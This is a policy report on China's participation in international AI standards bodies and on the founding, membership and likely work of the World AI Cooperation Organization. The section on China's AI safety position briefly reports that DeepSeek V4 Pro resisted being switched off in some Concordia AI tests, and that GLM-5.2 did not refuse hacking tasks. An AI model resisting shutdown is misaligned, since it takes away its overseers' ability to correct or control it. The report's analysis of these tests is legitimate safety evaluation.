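The industry ministry's 2024 guideline on AI standards set goals for 2026 of at least 50 new national and sector standards and Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones. China has probably met both goals, although officials had apparently not announced this by early December 2026. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) counts 83 national and 53 sector standards published as of July 2025. But SESEC's December report describes the same 83 only as "identified" for the national system, and some of them predate the guideline.

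Counting individual documents is safer. SESEC's two reports name 11 national AI standards issued in 2025. The guidance on smart terminals and agent connections followed in 2026, and its drafters had planned 16 parts. Counting each part separately would bring the total to 27, excluding sector standards and the work of other committees.

China's international goal was clear. The country had 106 experts registered with SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards, by July 2025, though taking part can mean only sending experts to meetings.

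### The facial-recognition proposal

In September 2017 the state-owned operator China Telecom sent the ITU's multimedia study group a *Proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* (2017). Two months later the ITU registered a project on using face recognition in "visual surveillance systems", according to its public record, *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017).

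The project attracted little outside attention for two years. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, based on leaked documents, that China Telecom, the equipment maker ZTE and the camera maker Dahua were among the companies proposing ITU standards for surveillance. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) explained the commercial motive, which is that a standard based on how Chinese products already work gives their makers a head start. Axios added that the use of such products against the Uighur minority made China's work on standards look worse.

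In March 2020 the project moved to the traditional procedure, in which governments can block a text. The ITU (2020) reported that the experts debated several ways forward that summer but reached no consensus. They agreed to stop work in April 2021. The record includes no reason, but the change of procedure after the leak suggests the objections were at least partly political.

Other video surveillance standards went ahead despite the defeat on face recognition. The responsible group completed three other texts on video surveillance at the same meeting in 2020, and three more in the month it dropped face recognition, according to the ITU (2021). In December 2022 the ITU approved requirements for high-definition surveillance cameras on 5G networks. All five supporters named in the ITU's *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2022) are Chinese. A vehicle recognition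 project has been open since 2018 and has shared two editors with the abandoned face recognition project. The ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* shows it still under study in the period that began in 2025.

The deadlock at the ITU did not keep face recognition out of other organisations. In December 2020, while the ITU project was stuck, the engineers' association IEEE authorised a standard on the technical requirements for face recognition systems, which it published in March 2023 (IEEE (2023)). This doesn't show that the same companies took their text to the IEEE.

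### Newer proposals on generative AI and agents

At SC 42, China leads work on TS 25568, a technical specification on the risks of generative AI. In December 2025, while it was still in development, experts from Alibaba Cloud, who also contribute to the international text, proposed a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They planned to keep the framework but change the technical content so much that the Chinese standard would not count as an adoption of the international one. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the Chinese standard first.

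China is leading work on the international text but still expects it not to suit domestic use. This is some evidence against the view that China uses SC 42 to export its domestic rules. One likely reason for the mismatch is that other countries would not accept China's rules on political content, which are central to its own chatbot standards.

Chinese organisations have been quick to propose standards for AI agents. In October 2025, a research academy under the industry ministry and several telecoms operators proposed work on connecting agents across networks (ITU's *Requirements and framework for AI-agent interconnection in future network* (2025)). In June 2026, a Beijing university and China Mobile made a similar proposal for 5G networks (ITU's *Requirements and framework of AI-agent communication in IMT-2020 networks and beyond* (2026)). The outcome of both proposals is not yet clear.

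The ITU has set up a group to study trust and identity for AI agents and scheduled its first meeting for November 2026 in Paris, according to CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents*. China published its national guidance on connecting agents in 2026 without waiting for the group. More than 70 companies helped write the guidance.

### What the counts measure

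The Japanese ministry compiles its figures to plan Japan's own work at the ITU. They cover all subjects, not only AI. The ministry counted contributions from the whole of 2025 and posts held in December.

| Country | Contributions | Rapporteurs | Editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,891 (47%) | 48 (32%) | 1,560 (68%) |
| South Korea | 525 | 23 | 239 |
| India | 225 | 4 | 109 |
| United States | 186 | 7 | 61 |
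| Japan | 160 | 15 | 52 |
| All countries | 4,033 | 152 | 2,286 |

In the early 2000s, China had one vice-chair and three rapporteurs in the ITU's standards arm, while American organisations had 22 chairs and vice-chairs and 60 rapporteurs. By 2021, China had 25 chairs and vice-chairs and 89 rapporteurs, while the United States had 5 and 16, according to SESEC.

These numbers still overstate influence. A contribution is only a submitted document, which the group may ignore. Many contributions also have several authors: China's State Grid, an electricity company, put its name to 217 in 2025 but submitted only ten alone. A single text can have several editors too. The multimedia group, which handles much of the ITU's work on AI, had 581 editors, 451 of them Chinese, for 286 projects. But experts from Japan and South Korea chaired the two working parties that met in July 2025 to move the group's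 texts towards approval (ITU (2025)).

Chinese companies also have a financial reason to make many submissions. Clingendael reports that central and regional governments reward companies that lead the development of standards. It also reports complaints from committee members that the volume of Chinese submissions can slow their work.

Low American participation also inflates China's share. Of the 186 American contributions, 140 went to the study group on transmission networks, 17 to the multimedia group and one to the group on future networks, where Chinese organisations proposed the work on agents. An uncontested text is easier to pass, but competitors may not contest it because they do not expect to need it. The Japanese ministry treats downloads as a rough sign of market influence and suspects that rarely downloaded texts circulate only within the ITU's own community. The most downloaded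 texts come from the groups responsible for transmission networks and video coding, where the ITU has long been strong.

China's position at ISO is more ordinary. It takes part in 778 technical committees, more than any other country, but runs the secretariats of 90, compared with 134 for Germany and 92 for the United States. Clingendael ranks China second in secretariats, although its table puts the United States slightly ahead.

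Chinese convenors lead two of SC 42's five working groups, on data and on computing methods. Chinese experts have led six published documents: two full international standards (on data quality and on the design of knowledge systems), two technical specifications and two reports. One of the specifications covers the controllability of automated AI systems, a subject that Chinese diplomats also stress. Five more documents were under way in December 2025.

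There is much less evidence on votes. Committee members told Clingendael that China sometimes persuades other countries to vote with it, which is officially against the rules, but the study does not identify a vote that China won this way. At 3GPP, the industry partnership that writes mobile phone standards, Chinese proposals are much less likely than others to succeed, partly because of their quality, according to research that Zhu and colleagues cite.

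Foreign adoption of Chinese standards is even harder to find. By September 2019 China had signed 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions, but Zhu and colleagues describe their practical effects as meagre. They add that some Belt and Road loans require the borrower to use Chinese standards, which could matter more than any agreement. In AI, most of the documented borrowing is by China from international standards. The Chinese committee has adopted SC 42's standards on AI terminology and management systems, and its standard on managing AI risks draws on an international one that European standards bodies have also adopted.

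### Dominance, routine or market power

The argument that China seeks dominance draws first on its own documents. Chinese officials and companies like to say that third-tier firms make products, second-tier firms make technology and first-tier firms make standards. Zhu and colleagues coded 38 policy documents related to AI standards and found that 19 call for taking Chinese standards abroad, more than call for any other aim. Some describe standards as a source of "discursive power", and 11 propose spreading them through the Belt and Road, which is the route that worries Basu. In July 2025 China's AI committee said it would push for other countries to adopt its benchmarks, including its way of evaluating artificial general intelligence.

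These sources are convincing evidence that China wants to influence technical standards for AI, but weaker evidence that it has succeeded. China may also seek that influence without intending to shut others out.

Other industrial powers also try to shape technical standards. The Biden administration published a national standards strategy for critical technologies in 2023, and the Trump administration wants American standards exported along with American AI. South Korea submitted 148 contributions to the ITU's security group in 2025, compared with China's 169. Indiplomacy (2026) reports that Singapore proposed an international standard on testing generative AI when it hosted SC 42 in April 2026.

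Chinese companies seem more like newcomers to the standards system than leaders of it. At a symposium in Beijing that April, experts from Huawei, Alibaba and other companies discussed their poor alignment with international standards and their difficulty adapting to foreign rules. The comparison with other countries is limited because few of them involve the state as heavily as China does, but 18 of the 38 policy documents call for a larger role for companies and markets.

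A third view is that popular products shape technical standards more than committees do. OpenAI's request format didn't need approval from an international committee, and developers support it because so many programs already use it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, gains customers by making its Kimi models accept this American format too.

China also learned from wireless networks that its huge home market was not enough to displace a product the rest of the world was using. In 2003, it planned to require its own security protocol, WAPI, in every wireless device sold in the country. It compromised after the United States and others objected, and Wi-Fi became the norm in China too, though government departments must still use WAPI.

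Zhu and colleagues think that scrutiny of Chinese proposals has pushed Beijing towards open-source software as another way to spread its technology. They doubt that Chinese companies, whose basic research they consider too weak, can set market standards beyond particular applications. They wrote this in 2025, before Chinese open models became as widely used as they are now, so their doubt may already be too strong. But a popular model does not necessarily set a standard, as Kimi shows.

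So far, China looks like an ambitious but fairly ordinary participant in SC 42. It leads the ITU's work by volume, but there is no clear proof that many people use the results. Researchers could test its influence better by using the ITU's public records to follow every proposal from China, South Korea and Japan since 2017. They could record whether each one became a Recommendation or stalled, and how much its text changed. If Chinese proposals passed at a similar rate and after similar changes, China would look like the other two countries. Dominance would be more plausible if its texts passed almost unchanged over other members' objections, and if foreign companies then had to buy Chinese patents to comply.

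Finding out whether countries have adopted Chinese standards requires a separate search of the laws and public tenders of those that buy Chinese networks or have joined WAICO. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) calls it an open question whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. A tender that cited a Chinese specification when an international one was available would be good evidence of adoption, especially if a Chinese loan paid for the equipment.

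AI agents are the clearest test of whether China can set standards through market power, because China already has national guidance on them and the ITU has barely begun its work. If developers outside China build agents to the Chinese specifications within a few years, China will have set a standard without winning an international vote. If Chinese developers instead adapt their agents to foreign formats to reach customers abroad, the guidance will have had little effect outside China.

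## Can the World AI Cooperation Organization make China a leader in AI governance?

By November 2026, WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Beijing, but the only known ratification was China's. Chinese diplomats have shown that they can bring governments together. To lead in AI governance, China would also need WAICO to change how other governments regulate, test or buy AI, and the organisation is not yet running.

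### From a speech to a treaty

When Li Qiang proposed the organisation in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, it sounded like a rule-making body. Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese foreign ministry said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. A month later, the UN General Assembly adopted the terms of reference for two UN AI bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. China supported both and continued with its own plan.

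Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) records that Xi promoted the plan at the APEC summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. At the launch of the white paper on global governance on 17 June 2026, officials said they were speeding up the preparations (CGTN, 2026). The signing took place on 16 July, just under a year after Li's speech.

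That is quick for a new intergovernmental organisation. The speed may reflect China's diplomatic weight, but it may also mean that the agreement requires little of the countries that sign it, since governments usually argue longest about money and obligations.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists signatories whose posts hint at what some members want. Laos and Pakistan sent their foreign ministers, but Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI and Indonesia its coordinating minister for economic affairs. An economics minister's signature is weak evidence of a government's motives, though it fits an interest in technology and investment better than an interest in writing global rules.

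The conference that opened the next day drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Twenty-nine countries had signed. Evidently quite a few governments attended without joining, though the exact number is unclear because the 102 includes organisations.

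Eight more countries signed two weeks later, seven of them on 31 July. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) describes ministers from Brunei and Togo signing alongside the ambassadors of Iran and Sudan and the acting head of Vietnam's embassy. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that Georgia and Tanzania also signed that day, and that Dominica had signed the day before.

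### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC lists 37 members by region and counts Russia as Asian:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Zambia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal, Algeria | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
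| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

On 9 November the foreign ministry said the organization had 38 members but did not name the newest, so one of the countries described below as absent may have joined.

Chatham House describes all of the first 29 members as countries of the Global South, though the label fits Russia, Belarus and Serbia poorly. None of the 29 belongs to the G7 or the European Union, but they include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which are large democracies with independent foreign policies. The membership of these three counts against the criticism that WAICO is a club of authoritarian states.

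The list includes seven of ASEAN's eleven members, but not the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand or Timor-Leste. It also leaves out Nigeria and Egypt in Africa, and Mexico and Argentina in Latin America.

India's absence from WAICO has a precedent. In September 2025 the leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization issued a declaration on AI that, in Geopolitechs' translation, named nine member states. India is also a member but was not named. All nine later joined WAICO. India also has other forums for its ideas about AI. It helped found the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group linked to the OECD, and hosted a world summit on AI in 2026. An Indian government that wants to speak for developing countries has little reason to strengthen a rival's organisation in Shanghai.

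The Gulf states did not act as a bloc. Oman was among the first signatories, and Iran, on the other side of the Gulf, joined two weeks later. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain are not on SESEC's list. The Saudi and Emirati governments have built much of their AI plans around American chips, which Washington can withhold. That would be a good reason for caution, though this explanation is inferred from their interests.

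A Chinese science exchange centre quoted by SESEC estimates that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's territory and population. Based on ordinary national statistics, their share of the population is about 40 per cent, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. Population also matters little in an organisation of states, where Dominica may have the same vote as Indonesia.

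A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand WAICO's membership greatly, mostly with countries from the Global South. More members would give WAICO a better claim to speak for developing countries but make it harder for them to agree on anything specific.

### What the agreement provides

According to SESEC's summary of the founding agreement, WAICO has two main organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council may set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. Any state may apply to join.

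In that summary, the clause on observers does not cover companies, universities or campaign groups. An American AI laboratory or a human rights organisation might be able to join a working group, but it would have no guaranteed seat at Council meetings. This omission is consistent with Beijing's preference for governance by states, and it gives critics such as Caster a stronger argument than general complaints about Chinese values. A cautious government, such as Singapore's, could still use observer status to follow the Council's work without joining.

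CCTV lists decision-making procedures among the agreement's contents but does not describe them. If the Council needs consensus, Brazil or Indonesia could block a text that offended Washington, and China could block one that offended Beijing. If a simple majority is enough, 20 of the 38 members could adopt a text, so China would need to persuade only 19 other governments, many of which borrow from its banks or use its networks.

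Neither CCTV nor SESEC mentions membership fees or a budget. As host and initiator, China will probably pay for much of the early work. That would make it easy for poor countries to join, but the Secretariat would depend on one government for its salaries, and officials in that position tend to avoid proposals their funder dislikes.

**Obligations.** According to CCTV, joining WAICO will not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on its development of AI. This promise is aimed at governments that fear having to choose between Beijing and Washington, and it helps explain how Kazakhstan and Indonesia could join. It will also make it hard for WAICO to impose safety rules on its members later, though they could still agree that a particular restriction was necessary.

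**Entry into force.** A government that signs a treaty like this one normally only states its intention to join, and becomes bound when it ratifies. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. Its one-sentence decision attaches no reservations. Three days later, the spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described China as the first member to ratify and the organisation as still in preparation.

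The 38 founding members have so far agreed to little beyond the idea of the organization. Some may take years to ratify, and others may never ratify at all. SESEC reported after the July signings that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. It had a headquarters city but had not announced who would lead it.

### How it compares with the UN and OECD bodies

WAICO enters a field that already has several organisations, all of them weak:

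| Body | Who takes part | Main work | Power over governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Member states, with states and intergovernmental bodies as possible observers | Training, technology projects, policy exchange | No announced means of enforcement |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Forty experts serving in a personal capacity | Reports on evidence about risks and benefits | None; its reports may not prescribe policy |
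| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and civil society also taking part | Discussion and exchange of experience | None |
| GPAI | Governments that accept the OECD's AI principles, and outside experts | Research, policy advice and pilot projects | None; the principles are voluntary |

None of these bodies can inspect a laboratory or stop a company from releasing a model. WAICO is unusual in having a treaty, its own secretariat and a mandate to arrange projects. SESEC calls it a counterpart to GPAI for developing countries. The two cover similar subjects, but GPAI asks its members to accept a set of principles first, while WAICO is open to any state.

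Countries can belong to both organisations. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belonged to GPAI before they signed the agreement in Shanghai, and Beijing has promised WAICO's members that they won't have to give up such ties. This suggests that WAICO is not the core of a rival order, which would probably require members to give them up. But dual membership cannot show which organisation's ideas a government will follow when it writes a law.

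The UN has a head start on WAICO, because its panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, the month WAICO's members signed their agreement. The panel aims to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. Such reports can influence governments without binding them, as those of the UN's climate panel have for decades. WAICO has not announced a scientific body, although its Council could create one.

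According to CCTV, supporting the UN is one of WAICO's three priorities, and WAICO's members are to help implement the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. WAICO could do this by running projects based on the UN panel's findings or by reporting its members' experience to the Global Dialogue. It could also compete with the UN for small governments' time. A digital ministry with one AI specialist cannot prepare properly for meetings in Geneva, New York and Shanghai, and will probably favour the organizer that offers equipment and pays for flights.

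### China's position on AI safety

WAICO's stated objectives include promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. But safety is not among WAICO's three work priorities, which include capacity-building and matching countries that need technology with suppliers. If officials keep to these priorities, WAICO will mostly help to spread AI, and other bodies will have to deal with the dangers.

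China's own position gives more weight to loss of control than WAICO's priorities do. Chatham House interprets this position as opposition to a form of artificial general intelligence in which models train themselves and create a system beyond human control. It adds that human control in China means, in practice, control by Party bodies such as the CAC.

Being good at controlling what a chatbot says about politics gives a government less of an advantage in controlling advanced AI than it may seem to. The CAC's compulsory tests are designed largely to catch forbidden answers. A model that passes them all could still resist being switched off, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in some of Concordia AI's tests.

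China's closest equivalent to Britain's AI Security Institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched in February 2025. It gives foreign safety institutes a Chinese counterpart and brings together some of the country's best researchers. However, the association has no regulatory powers, so it cannot make a company hand over a model for testing. The CAC can, but it has focused far more on content.

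Chinese developers' record on publishing their safety work is uneven. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish how they would assess severe risks and at what point they would consider a risk intolerable. Two years later, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model did not refuse the practical hacking tasks that American testers set. DeepSeek's new risk policy and its evaluation by Concordia AI are real progress, but both are voluntary, and the company could drop them under commercial pressure.

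China did not sign the Paris Call, an international declaration of November 2026, but this is weak evidence that it rejects cooperation on safety. It signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in Britain in 2023 and the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Beijing may prefer texts that governments negotiate among themselves, or it may now want to put its effort into WAICO. Whatever the reason, a country that wants to lead in AI governance loses some credibility when it stays out of a safety initiative led by others, as Washington did in 2025.

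WAICO could improve China's standing on safety most by scrutinizing China itself. China is by far the strongest AI developer among the members, so its models would be the obvious ones to test jointly. If Beijing let engineers from Brazil or Malaysia test a Chinese model before release and publish their findings, other governments would have a reason to take its talk of shared control seriously.

### The talks with Washington

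The United States is not a member of WAICO, and American companies make most of the strongest models. WAICO therefore cannot settle the most dangerous questions about AI, such as what to do if a model escapes its developer's control or if one country mistakes an AI failure for an attack. China and the United States have to deal with these questions directly with each other.

China and the United States have some experience of reaching agreement on AI. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement was not a treaty and had no means of verification, but each government could cite the other's account.

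In September 2026, contacts between China and the United States led to a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xi and President Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The incident channel may prove more useful than the presidents' discussions, because officials can use it without first agreeing on what caused an incident or which country is ahead in AI. To work, it needs a named office on each side, a shared understanding of what counts as an incident and an expected response time.

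Leaders' remarks after a summit are a weaker kind of commitment. They become firmer when both governments publish the same wording, and firmer still when ministries turn it into instructions. If an understanding appears only in one side's account or in an official's comments to reporters, the other side can easily deny it later.

China's bilateral talks with the United States limit WAICO, because they confirm that China takes the gravest AI risks there and not to its own organisation. Smaller countries have no seat in those talks, although a serious accident could harm them too. The talks could therefore also help WAICO, whose members could reasonably ask China to report to the Council on what it discusses with the United States. If China agreed, membership would give them information they could not get elsewhere.

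### Rules, votes or projects

Chatham House expects China to use WAICO to lead the drafting of rules and norms, and thinks the popularity of Chinese models makes this possible. In July 2025, officials did put guidelines first. By July 2026, however, they had moved capacity-building to the top of the list and were reassuring governments that membership would bring no needless restrictions. Ma's guidelines are not among the three priorities. Beijing may have found that potential members wanted technology more than rules, or it may be waiting to return to rules until the organisation is running.

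Another difficulty, according to SESEC, is that most members have limited technical capabilities. A government with few AI engineers can vote for a guideline on testing models but cannot easily write one or check whether a supplier follows it. If WAICO does produce guidelines in its early years, Chinese experts will probably write most of the text. That could give China real influence at little expense, but it would also give other members a reason not to treat the guidelines as their own.

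Coordinating votes at the UN would be simpler, because members would only have to meet before each session and agree on a position. But their 38 votes are well short of the 97 needed for a majority when all 193 UN members vote. China already works with a larger group of countries through the Group of Friends on capacity-building, and its 2024 resolution on AI passed by consensus, so it has not needed a voting bloc so far. WAICO would matter more in a contested vote, for instance on whether governments alone should decide rules for AI, but members such as Brazil and Cuba might well vote differently on that.

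Projects are most likely to be the organisation's main business. CCTV describes its second priority as a platform for matching supply and demand, through which members are to run "AI+" programmes suited to their own conditions and build open-source software together. Officials want results that are practical and within people's reach. The organisation has taken this language directly from China's domestic AI programme.

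Suppose Zambia's agriculture ministry asks the Secretariat to match it with a supplier of software that recognises crop diseases from a photograph taken on a farmer's phone. The Secretariat might pass the request to the other members. A Chinese company might then offer a model it already sells, and a Brazilian research institute one trained on tropical crops. Zambia would pick one, test it for a season and sign a contract. If the Secretariat sent the request to every member and published the terms, Zambia would have more choice than in a bilateral deal. But if the request went only to companies in Shanghai, WAICO would be acting as their sales office, despite being set up by treaty.

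On this evidence, WAICO will probably spend its first years mainly arranging projects, with some diplomatic coordination and few binding rules. Blablová's description of it as a container for work China already does fits best so far, though norms may still spread with the projects, as Blablová also expects.

### What the first two years would have to show

Ratifications will be the earliest measure. Taking the agreement through a parliament requires some political effort, which signing it at a ceremony does not. If most of the 38 signatories have ratified by the end of 2028, including Brazil and Indonesia, Beijing will have a real organisation. If only a handful of its closest partners have, that would suggest that many governments signed mainly to be polite.

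WAICO's staffing and budget will show how much control members other than China have. China can hardly avoid a large role, but it could accept a secretary-general from another country, publish the accounts and let other members propose projects. The most convincing sign of independence would be China carrying out a Council decision it had argued against. If two years of minutes recorded no disagreement, the members would be either deciding nothing important or settling important matters elsewhere.

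WAICO's projects are best compared with what China was doing before. The Laos centre and the weather-warning system already existed, so moving them under WAICO's name would add nothing. A project would count as new if more than one country supplied it, or if a member without close ties to Beijing got help it had previously failed to get.

Researchers could test the organization's influence at the UN by checking whether members' votes on AI change after they join, and whether the votes of similar countries that stayed out change in the same way. They would have to account for existing ties, since governments already close to China were more likely to sign. Comparing Vietnam with Thailand, or Kenya with Nigeria, would be more useful than comparing Cuba with Canada.

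Two years is long enough for the Council to adopt at least one guideline and for a few members to use it. A Malaysian regulation or Kenyan tender that copied a sentence from a WAICO guideline would be stronger evidence of Chinese leadership than ten more signatures. Leadership on safety should be judged by whether members report AI accidents to one another, including accidents involving Chinese models.
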